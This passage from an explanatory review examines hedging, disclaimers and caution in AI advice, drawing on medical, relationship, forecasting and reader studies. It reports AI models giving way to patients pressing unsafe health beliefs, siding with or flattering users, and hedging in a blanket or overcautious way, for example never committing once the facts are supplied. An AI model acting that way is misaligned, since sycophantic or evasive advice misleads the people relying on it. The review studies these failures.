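The models did give conditional advice of this kind about other treatments. In a keyword search, 291 of the 293 answers mentioning certain antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) presented them as an addition to another treatment or for patients who had improved only partly. Of 541 answers mentioning a benzodiazepine for anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that other drugs come first. These conditions agreed with the models' ratings, which put the drugs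 slightly below zero as first choices. Patients got a vaguer version, such as "sometimes doctors add a low-dose antipsychotic", and seldom a dose. However, the search shows only that a condition appeared near the drug's name, and a model might write the condition without acting on it.

### Disclaimers and warnings in medical answers

Another kind of warning, an explicit statement that the model is not a medical professional, has nearly vanished from AI answers to health questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 common health questions, three times each. The disclaimer appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model,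 GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the decline was uneven, since Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer 57.2% of the time in 2024.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which models still give. In the mental health audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo referred patients to a professional in 94% of answers and said it was not a doctor in 12%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 100% and 0%. A researcher could therefore report that OpenAI's models had hardly changed by counting only referrals, or that they had become much less cautious by counting only statements that they were not doctors.

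The disclaimers that models have since dropped did not match the danger of the question well. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of answers about mental health, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions. They tracked risk better on medical images. GPT-4 Turbo added one to 34% of its mammogram readings overall and to 52% of those in the most suspicious category. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Without that adaptation, the disclaimers would not help a reader tell a serious case from a minor one.

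A cautiously worded reply can also give a patient permission to do something dangerous. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a patient presses an unsafe belief over five messages, citing personal experience, friends and articles before finally demanding agreement. They chose topics on which public health guidance is clear, and a physician checked the safe position for every case, so these questions do have right answers. They ran 20 model configurations, most of them open-weight, and had another model label each reply as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The share of unsafe replies rose from 5.9% at the first message to 58.5% after the patient cited personal experience and 75.7% at the last message.

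Many of the unsafe replies contained a warning. A model might mention the risk and recommend a doctor, then explain how to monitor symptoms or space the doses, which implicitly permits the patient to go ahead. Joy and Farhan give no overall share for such replies, and they told the judge to count any reply that mixed warnings with support as unsafe, so the finding depends partly on that rule. The rule seems right for advice, because a patient acts on the permission. Scoring the same replies by how many hedges they contain would rate them as careful.

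Ambiguous replies made up another 20.3%. Llama 3.3 70B had a fairly low rate of unsafe agreement, 34.7%, but was ambiguous in 36.3% of replies. GPT-5.4 mini was unsafe in 21.9% and ambiguous in only 3.5%, so a model can resist pressure without becoming vague. When patients cited the opinions of friends and family, unsafe agreement fell to 39.0% across all models, but ambiguity rose to 46.3%. Joy and Farhan argue that a patient who hears no clear objection may take the lack of one as consent.

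An answer can also leave out useful content without hedging. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 60 low-risk health questions in many wordings, some in medical terms and some in the looser language of a person who knows little medicine. Refusals and heavy disclaimers were almost absent. On a scale from 1 to 5, the looser wording made answers worse by about 0.12 points for oversimplification, 0.10 for completeness and 0.08 for practical guidance. These losses were small but appeared in all five models, and a check of 230 answers found no factual errors that could explain them. Answers were slightly thinner for the English prompts that opened by acknowledging that the model was not a doctor, although this opening might have drawn out more content if the models were holding back to avoid blame.

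### Relationship advice and the forum as a yardstick

For personal dilemmas, van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, used a community's judgement in place of a key. The study took 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where strangers give advice and vote on it, and compared the top-voted comment on each post with replies from four low-cost models. The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flag" about as often as the commenters. They differed in what they recommended, which the study measured by counting words:

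leave ratio = "leave" words / ("leave" words + "stay" words)

"Break up" and "walk away" count as leaving language, and "communicate" and "couples therapy" count as staying language. The table compares all posts with 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments used leaving language.

| Source of advice | All posts | Posts with strong agreement on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
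| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models seem to respond to the facts of a case but start from a much more cautious position than the commenters. On the posts with strong agreement, every model's ratio rose by 0.14 to 0.20 and stayed at roughly the same fraction of the commenters' ratio. The gap between models and commenters is widest on these posts, and van Nuenen concludes that the models have a ceiling on directive advice however clear the case is. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because the models' ratios also rose, and choosing posts on which commenters agreed about leaving raises the commenters' ratio by construction.

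The models' advice changed only a little with how they classified a case. On 891 posts that all four models classified as involving harm, their leave ratio averaged 0.39, compared with 0.28 on posts that none of them did. Their use of therapeutic words like "boundaries" and "healing" was closer to a blanket habit. They used such words on nearly every topic, while commenters used them heavily on some topics and hardly at all on others. When one poster asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment suggested dividing it in proportion to income, while a model's reply discussed honouring one's boundaries around financial security.

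This style is partly a default that prompting can change. In a test on 500 posts, van Nuenen told the models to respond as a forum commenter would. The gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in recommending an exit by 38%.

The forum's judgments aren't a reliable standard for good advice, and van Nuenen doesn't treat them as one. Voters reward certainty, and commenters hear only one side of a story and can't check whether the poster has the money to leave or a place to go. Strong agreement may also reflect how familiar a story is more than how clear the case is, since controlling partners account for 28% of the posts with strong agreement but 8% of all posts. It may be defensible for a model to suggest a conversation before a break-up, but much less so when the partner tracks the poster's location and restricts her friendships.

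### When indirect advice is a virtue

Some researchers count indirectness as a fault. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image. It studies personal advice because people who ask for it rarely state a belief that a model could confirm or deny. According to *FIGS* (2026), the version of *ELEPHANT* published in 2026 uses a language model to flag each reply that validates the user's feelings, accepts the user's framing, or is indirect, meaning that it hedges or suggests. By that definition, "you might want to apologise" counts against a model even if an apology is the right advice.

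*FIGS* criticises this approach because warmth raises the score. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote cold replies designed to avoid all three flags. These replies passed *ELEPHANT*, but most failed a separate check for an appropriate amount of validation.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, offer the fullest defence of hedging. Psychologists count hedging as one sign of conversational receptiveness, which means showing that you have considered another person's view while still disagreeing with it. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong, to make the comments more receptive. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but their sycophancy scores, which included *ELEPHANT*'s flags, rose sharply. Such measures therefore penalize telling people gently that they were wrong.

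In a preregistered study with 200 people, rewriting human comments to be gentler raised their quality rating by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, and by 1.66 among people who agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Rewriting models' replies raised their rating by only 0.13, probably because they were already gentle. The rewrites changed more than the hedges, so the result doesn't show that people like hedging as such. The researchers also left out posts about abuse, where the case for plain speech is strongest.

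A softer tone can change the substance of advice. Isley and colleagues tested for this by presenting each conflict once from the user's side and once in the third person. A score of 0.5 means that the model's verdict doesn't favour the user when the user tells the story, and three recent commercial models scored 0.47 to 0.50. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so it began to favour the user. When the model settled its verdict first and then revised the wording, the score was 0.48. Training that rewards a cautious tone could also change the advice, though this experiment involved only prompts.

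A kind answer can still be unhelpful. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) use a deletion test, in which raters mentally remove every sentence that only comforts and ask whether a useful answer remains. In one example, a user has lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that advises taking time to process the news and calling friends would have almost nothing left after the deletions. They scored 4,134 replies from 18 models to 230 scenarios. In scenarios where the user faced an awkward fact, such as a missed eligibility deadline, the failure rate ranged from zero for five models to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B.

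Newer models did much better. The failure rate fell from 17.0% for GPT-4o to zero for GPT-5.4, and from 32.3% for GPT-4o mini to 2.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. Some models had the opposite fault of offering solutions to people who only wanted to be heard, which DeepSeek-V3 did in 22.9% of such cases. Ariel and Laban also tracked how each training stage of OLMo 2, an open model, changed its responses to users who were both distressed and facing an obstacle. The base model failed 52.3% of the time, and training it to imitate example answers left that figure unchanged. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, cut it to 13.8%. Preference training therefore doesn't always favour comfort over content, even though public reward models often prefer vague answers.

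These low rates don't show that new models hedge well, because Ariel and Laban deliberately exempt caution that explains a risk, and their test removes comforting sentences, not hedges. Their results do show that a reply can be soft in manner without being empty. In a further set of 80 replies, 28 flattered or indulged the user and 6 lacked substance, but only 3 did both.

### Changing the fact that the answer depends on

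When a model writes "it depends on your mortgage rate," researchers can check that claim by changing the rate and seeing whether the recommendation changes, even if the advice has no single right answer. The test below is a proposal, not an established benchmark.

The closest published study to a test of conditional advice is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, in which van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 Reddit dilemmas in ways that should not matter and counted how often four models changed their verdicts. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as would change if the models were asked the same question again. Retelling the story in a more neutral first person or in the third person changed 24.3%. A test of conditional advice therefore has to change one fact that should matter, leave everything else the same, and repeat every question.

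Suppose a homeowner with $10,000 to spare asks, "Should I repay the mortgage early or invest?" The prompt supplies the other relevant facts. The owner has an emergency fund and no dearer debts, the lender charges no fee for early repayment, and a savings account pays 4%. The test then has four steps:

1. Ask without giving the rate, and record which facts the answer depends on and any threshold. Suppose the model advises repaying above 6%, investing below 4%, and going by one's attitude to risk in between.
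2. Ask again in new conversations, 20 times with a rate of 2% and 20 times with a rate of 8%.
3. Repeat the questions with an irrelevant change, such as the lender's name, to see how much the answers vary by themselves.
4. Black out the rate in the answers and have judges label each one "invest", "repay" or "neither".

Both rates justify a firm answer. At 2%, repaying $10,000 saves $200 in the first year, while the savings account earns $400 before tax at no real risk. At 8%, repaying saves a certain $800, and a share fund would have to return more than 8% to beat it. Each branch of the advice then gets a score:

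score at 2% = share "invest" − share "repay"

score at 8% = share "repay" − share "invest"

The changed-fact score is the average of the two branch scores. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for any adviser whose answers don't respond to the rate. For example, if an adviser recommends repaying 70% of the time and investing 30% of the time at both rates, the branch scores are −0.4 and 0.4, which average to zero. The table shows four invented advisers, with the numbers of "invest", "repay" and "neither" answers in that order.

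| Adviser | Answers at 2% | Answers at 8% | Branch scores | Changed-fact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives real conditional advice | 18, 1, 1 | 0, 19, 1 | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Always recommends repaying | 0, 20, 0 | 0, 20, 0 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| Hedges everything | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Commits mainly to repaying | 4, 0, 16 | 0, 18, 2 | 0.20, 0.90 | 0.55 |

The blanket hedger may sound reasonable until the tester supplies the facts it lists. Without the interest rate, its answer is that the choice depends on the rate, the owner's goals and their tolerance for risk. Given a rate of 8%, its answer is that the rate is important but the choice also depends on goals and tolerance for risk. If the tester supplies those too and the model still recommends neither option, its advice doesn't depend on any of the three facts it listed.

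The last adviser in the table responds to the rate, but it commits mainly when the recommendation is safe, since few people blame an adviser for telling them to pay off a debt. Its average hides this pattern, so a tester should report the branches separately.

Testing intermediate rates adds two checks. If the model recommends repaying above 6%, its answers should switch at around that rate. A switch at 3% would mean that the stated condition doesn't match the model's own advice, and the tester could discover this without deciding which threshold is correct. The model should also sound least sure in the middle of the range. At 5%, the owner must weigh a certain saving of $500 against an uncertain gain from shares, so the choice depends on the owner's values. The tester can then change a preference instead of a fact, from "I lose sleep over debt" to "debt doesn't bother me", and see whether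 the recommendation changes.

The same method suits the audits described above. A tester could take the OCD case, add that the patient has improved only partly after 12 weeks on a first drug, and see whether the antipsychotics move from a footnote to the main suggestion. In a relationship post, the tester could change whether the partner stopped checking the phone when asked. Experts may disagree on the right advice for either version, but the tester can still compare the model's recommendation with the condition it stated.

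A high score would not prove that the advice is good. A model could pass the mortgage test by recalling the common advice to repay expensive debt first, so a serious version needs less familiar facts. A model might also react to any prominent number in a prompt, and the irrelevant edits would be a check on this only if some of them were prominent too.

The test could also compare copies of a model trained with and without a penalty for confident errors, which the training experiments did not do. A penalty that taught the model only to sound cautious would make "neither" answers more common at 2%, 5% and 8% alike, while one that taught it where its advice is uncertain would make them more common mainly at 5%.

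## Studies with people: forecasters under penalty and readers of hedged advice

Without a training experiment on advice, the closest parallel is human advisers, who for decades have faced penalties for their errors. Researchers have scored some of their forecasts against later events. Other researchers have studied how hedged answers affect what readers believe and do.

### Intelligence analysts who were too cautious

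Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 15 analysts who wrote about the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts put a numerical probability beside their forecasts in the internal versions of their reports, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely" and 9 in 10 for "almost certain". Outside experts later recorded whether the events had happened, which gave the researchers 1,514 forecasts to score.

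The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. Their forecasts fell on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their AUROC was 0.94. That figure isn't comparable with the AUROC of a language model's hedges, which measures how well the hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, whereas a forecaster who gave every event the same average chance would have scored 0.240.

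Their probabilities were nevertheless too close to 50 percent, by about 8 percentage points on average. People usually grow more overconfident as questions get harder, but these analysts grew more underconfident. Their median underconfidence was 11 points on harder forecasts and 4 on easier ones, and it was also larger on forecasts that mattered more to policy. Writing in Policy Options, the researchers attribute this to the pressure on analysts to get the hard and important calls right. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and to sceptical readers in government.

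This is what one would expect if a penalty made advisers more timid without making them less knowledgeable. The study can't confirm it, because all its analysts were under that pressure. Another possible explanation is that each forecast passed through a manager and often through colleagues, and combining several opinions tends to pull a probability towards the middle.

The good scores also leave out the vaguest forecasts. Of the 2,315 forecasts in the reports, 372 used words such as "could" or "might" that were too imprecise to translate into a number. Another 381 had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. About a third of the forecasts therefore could not be clearly right or wrong. If the analysts were protecting themselves, they probably did so in these forecasts. But they rarely gave a scorable forecast between 40% and 60%, which Mandel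 and Barnes take as evidence that they were not simply playing safe. Counting the "could" and "might" forecasts as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in phrases such as "likely", after translating the phrases into numbers. As before, calibration and discrimination were very good and the forecasts were underconfident. So human advisers' verbal hedges can be very informative even when they are somewhat too cautious.

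### Overstated chances of rain

Weather forecasters face a more lopsided penalty, at least if they work for a television audience. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 forecasts by the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster and website, with rainfall records for 42 places. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were about right, so the channel mainly exaggerated the chance of rain on days that were likely to stay dry.

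The writer Nate Silver attributed this to how viewers assign blame, in a 2012 article quoted in *the weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012). People don't mind when rain is forecast and the day turns out nice, but they curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that if the forecast were unbiased, "we'd probably be in trouble".

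Bickel and Kim, who had worked with Rose to understand the channel's procedure, attribute the bias to its software instead. Forecasters set the probability indirectly, by changing a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that would fit the new description. It treated any chance of rain up to 29% as a dry forecast, so 5% and 20% fit a dry description equally well. Both explanations could be true, since a company whose viewers punish only one kind of error has little reason to fix a tool that errs in the other direction. But the rainfall data can't show that blame caused the bias.

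The same forecasts mostly avoided giving a 50% chance of rain. Eight days ahead, the channel gave a 50% chance 95 times and a 60% chance 4,082 times. According to a longer extract from Silver's article in *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012), the channel rounded 50% up or down because an even chance might seem "wishy-washy" to consumers. If so, pressure from the audience made the forecasts both more cautious about rain and less open about doubt. A chatbot could face the same two pressures if its developer penalizes confident errors while its raters dislike "I'm not sure".

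### Blame for false alarms and for misses

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how agencies respond when they are blamed alternately for missed threats and false alarms. American intelligence agencies took the blame for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. After a miss, an agency warns more readily. This produces false alarms, and when critics attack the agency for them, it becomes slower to warn.

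Tetlock and Mellers explain the limits of this cycle with two forecasters who are equally good at telling unstable governments from stable ones. One fears misses and warns on slight evidence, so he catches most collapses but raises many false alarms. The other fears false alarms and misses more collapses. Blame can make either forecaster behave like the other, but it doesn't make them better at reading the evidence. In the terms used for models, blame changes how strongly they hedge but not their AUROC.

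They also expect blame to make language vaguer. They argue that an agency that has to answer for unpredictable events does best to write estimates that are "qualification-laden, open-ended, and nonfalsifiable". Almost any later event would fit their invented example, an estimate that North Korea will quite likely continue its threats, but that a new leader raises the possibility of a sharp change towards either confrontation or conciliation.

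This is an argument from psychology and game theory, and Tetlock and Mellers call the curves they draw for the two forecasters speculative. Mandel and Barnes's data support the argument only in part, since their analysts made many vague forecasts but were bold and accurate in most of the rest. Tetlock and Mellers propose a remedy that resembles a proper scoring rule. Analysts would state numerical probabilities for well-defined events, and agencies would score large numbers of these forecasts, giving equal weight to overprediction and underprediction. Politicians who care more about one kind of error would have to say so openly instead of leaving analysts to guess.

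### Correcting a hedge that is too strong

Mandel and Barnes showed that excessive caution can be easy to repair if the forecasts are in the right order. They made every forecast more extreme with the formula:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Here f is the original probability, t is the corrected one, and a controls the strength of the correction. When a = 1, the forecast doesn't change. The best fit to the analysts' record was a = 2.2. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and raising 3 to the power 2.2 gives odds of about 11.2 to 1, which is 92%. The same steps turn 60% into 71% and leave 50% unchanged.

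Suppose two financial advisers each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Both say "probably" on half the questions and "I think" on the other half, which their clients take to mean a 75% and a 60% chance of being right. The timid adviser knows which answers are more likely to be right but understates the chance for all of them. The careless adviser uses the two phrases at random.

| | "Probably": right answers | "I think": right answers | ECE | Brier | Brier after relabelling | AUROC |
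|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid adviser | 46 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 0.125 | 0.163 | 0.146 | 0.69 |
| Careless adviser | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.125 | 0.181 | 0.160 | 0.50 |

The formula adjusts the probabilities for the timid adviser's phrases to 92% and 71%, close to the true rates of 92% and 68%. A client willing to act without checking at 90% or higher can now act on 50 answers, 4 of which are wrong.

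No formula can do this for the careless adviser. The best relabelling replaces both phrases with "80% sure". This brings the ECE to zero, but every answer then carries the same hedge, so the client must check all 100 answers or accept 20 errors. Relabelling doesn't change the AUROC, so the AUROC shows in advance how much a correction can achieve.

The Weather Channel's forecasts fall into both groups. Replacing the same-day forecasts of 20% with 5.5% would alone cut the average Brier score from 0.095 to about 0.089. Eight days ahead, the forecasts scored 0.188, worse than the 0.167 the channel would have scored by always stating the average chance of rain. Those eight-day forecasts had a correlation of only 0.18 with actual rain, so even the best straight-line correction would remove only about 3% of the uncertainty, compared with 38% for the same-day forecasts.

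Relabelling has practical limits too. Mandel and Barnes found that it cut the average gap between forecast and outcome from 12.7 to 4.2 points, but they tested the formula on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. When they rounded the results to the analysts' own scale, 90% became 100%, so "almost certain" became certain. They also warn that officials who know a source is too cautious may already be adjusting for it, in which case relabelled forecasts would be corrected twice.

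Liu and Cohan found that a phrase's meaning shifts between subjects, and this is the main obstacle for language models. A table of corrections built on history questions could mislead readers on medical questions.

### A hedge that makes people check

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how readers act on hedges in a preregistered experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer, and let them use any resource they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were right. One group saw them without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The fourth group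 had no AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Based the answer on their own web search | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

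First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 points, apparently because people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Accuracy also rose with impersonal hedges, but by too little to rule out chance.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no likelier to be wrong than a plain one. The experiment therefore shows that hedges make people more wary, but not that informative hedges help. Participants seem to have become warier of the whole system, including its plain answers. People in the first-person group were right about 74% of the time on plain answers and 76% on hedged ones, compared with 64% for the group that saw no hedges.

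General wariness was bound to help here, because the AI was right only half the time and people who searched for themselves were right 74% of the time. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, people who dropped its answer and searched alone because of a random hedge would usually have done worse. Current models are right far more than half the time on many subjects, so blanket hedging by them could make readers' decisions worse.

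### Whether readers can tell which answers are wrong

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers judge a model's accuracy from its wording. In two experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and from a version of GPT-4o on trivia.

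People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how often the answers were right. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities, which the readers never saw. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the usable information the models had about their errors.

In the other experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation with low, medium or high confidence, and at three lengths. Readers trusted explanations that said "I am not sure" least and those that said "I am sure" most, with "I am somewhat sure" in between. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them pick out the wrong answers. A long explanation may therefore undo some of a hedge's effect.

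After the experiment, Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, as if the model had chosen its hedges well. In these cases readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that always hedged well might help readers more, because these participants had seen hedges unrelated to the model's confidence throughout and so could not have learned to rely on them.

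However, their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Few participants knew the subjects, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They could learn from a well-placed hedge that an answer was doubtful, but not what the right answer was. People in Kim and colleagues' study could search, and those in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game could decline to rely on the agent. A hedge is more useful to the borrower with the student loan if they can read a fee schedule or call a lender.

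### Experiments from 2026

In a direct test, two groups of readers would see the same answers with the same number of hedges. The hedges would be on the likely errors for one group and placed at random for the other, and researchers would compare the two groups' decisions. No 2026 experiment on AI advice seems to have done this, although Zhou and colleagues came close in 2024 with an invented agent. Three newer studies address parts of the question.

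*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) used a puzzle in which one player tells another where to place a piece. In one part of the study, 210 people read messages from the player placing the pieces and rated from 0 to 100 how likely each placement was to be correct. The difference between their average ratings of correct and wrong placements shows how much the messages helped them tell the two apart.

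| Messages | How confident they seemed | Correct minus wrong ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| Described | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| Self-hedged | 56.6 | 8.8 |

The hedged and self-hedged messages seemed almost equally unsure, yet readers learned about three times as much from the hedged ones. This is good evidence that texts expressing similar amounts of doubt can differ in how much information they give. It is weaker evidence for the value of hedges themselves, because the described messages helped readers a good deal without seeming any less confident. The self-hedged group was also small, at 42 people, and the researchers treat it as exploratory.

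More detailed signals of doubt do not always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty in a model's output on individual words or word fragments, on the relations that the text asserts, and once for the whole answer. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more. Marks on relations made people click fewer links and search the web less, while they reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. Readers may assume that an answer with carefully marked doubts has already been checked. The study tested added marks, not worded hedges, so its findings may not apply to words like "probably".

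*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people see correct or incorrect verdicts, stated with high or low certainty, and choose whether to use the verdict or do more research. If the four combinations are equally common, the stated certainty carries no information, and a participant who notices would be right to ignore it. Such designs can measure how strongly people react to certainty and, as Steyvers and colleagues did, compare cases where the certainty matches the verdict's accuracy with cases where it doesn't. They can't show what people would do with an adviser they had learned to trust.

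### Readers who discount common hedges

The more often an adviser hedges correct answers, the less attention a reader should pay to the hedges. Suppose an adviser gets 80 of 100 answers right. If the adviser hedges 10% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 8 of the 18 hedged answers are right, so a hedge should lower the reader's confidence in an answer from 80% to 44%. If the adviser hedges 90% of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, 72 of the 92 hedged answers are right, so a hedge should lower the reader's confidence only to 78%.

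Researchers have largely not tested whether real readers adjust to an AI in this way. No experiment seems to have let people use an adviser that hedges nearly everything for long enough to see whether they start ignoring the hedges. Kim and colleagues' participants saw only eight questions, and Zhou and colleagues' agent stopped hedging needlessly partway through.

The closest evidence comes from languages in which hedges are more common. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models to express certainty or doubt when answering exam questions. In English, 96% of GPT-4o's answers used moderate or strong wording, but in Japanese 59% used weak wording such as "I think", which matches how linguists have described Japanese speakers' habits.

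They then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on that answer or look it up. The French and German groups treated weak and moderate wording much as they did in English. The Japanese group relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, however weakly or strongly they were worded.

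Because the study compares each person with themselves, the result can't be explained by one group being more trusting. But these readers had learned over years of conversation with other people how much weight to give a Japanese hedge. The result suggests that common hedges lose force, though it can't show how quickly readers would discount a chatbot's hedges, or whether they would also start to overlook the useful ones.

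To measure the risk of strong wording, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of such answers that people relied on. For GPT-4o, the result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. Models express more doubt in Japanese, but their confident answers were no safer for Japanese readers.

### Liking an adviser and deciding well

There is some evidence that people prefer decisive answers, but it is limited. The human ratings described earlier favour plain texts only slightly. Kim and colleagues' participants were less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person, and one complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers". Impersonal hedges had no such effect, and neither kind changed how competent or honest people thought the system was. Those participants had good reason to be annoyed, since the hedges did not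 indicate which answers were wrong. Researchers have yet to show that people dislike useful hedges.

The evidence that informative hedges improve decisions is strongest where a reader chooses between trusting an answer and checking it, as in Zhou and colleagues' game, although that study was small and its agent was scripted. Steyvers and colleagues found that such hedges improved readers' judgement of the answers. This did not lead to better choices, because the readers had no other source to turn to.

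These two findings can conflict. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the same hedges made people more accurate and less willing to use the system, so a company that judged wording by how many users came back would have removed them. Conflict is less likely if users find out which answers were wrong, because they can then see whether the hedges helped. Trivia players find out within seconds, but someone who repays a loan early may never learn whether investing the money would have been better. No experiment described here followed people through such a decision.
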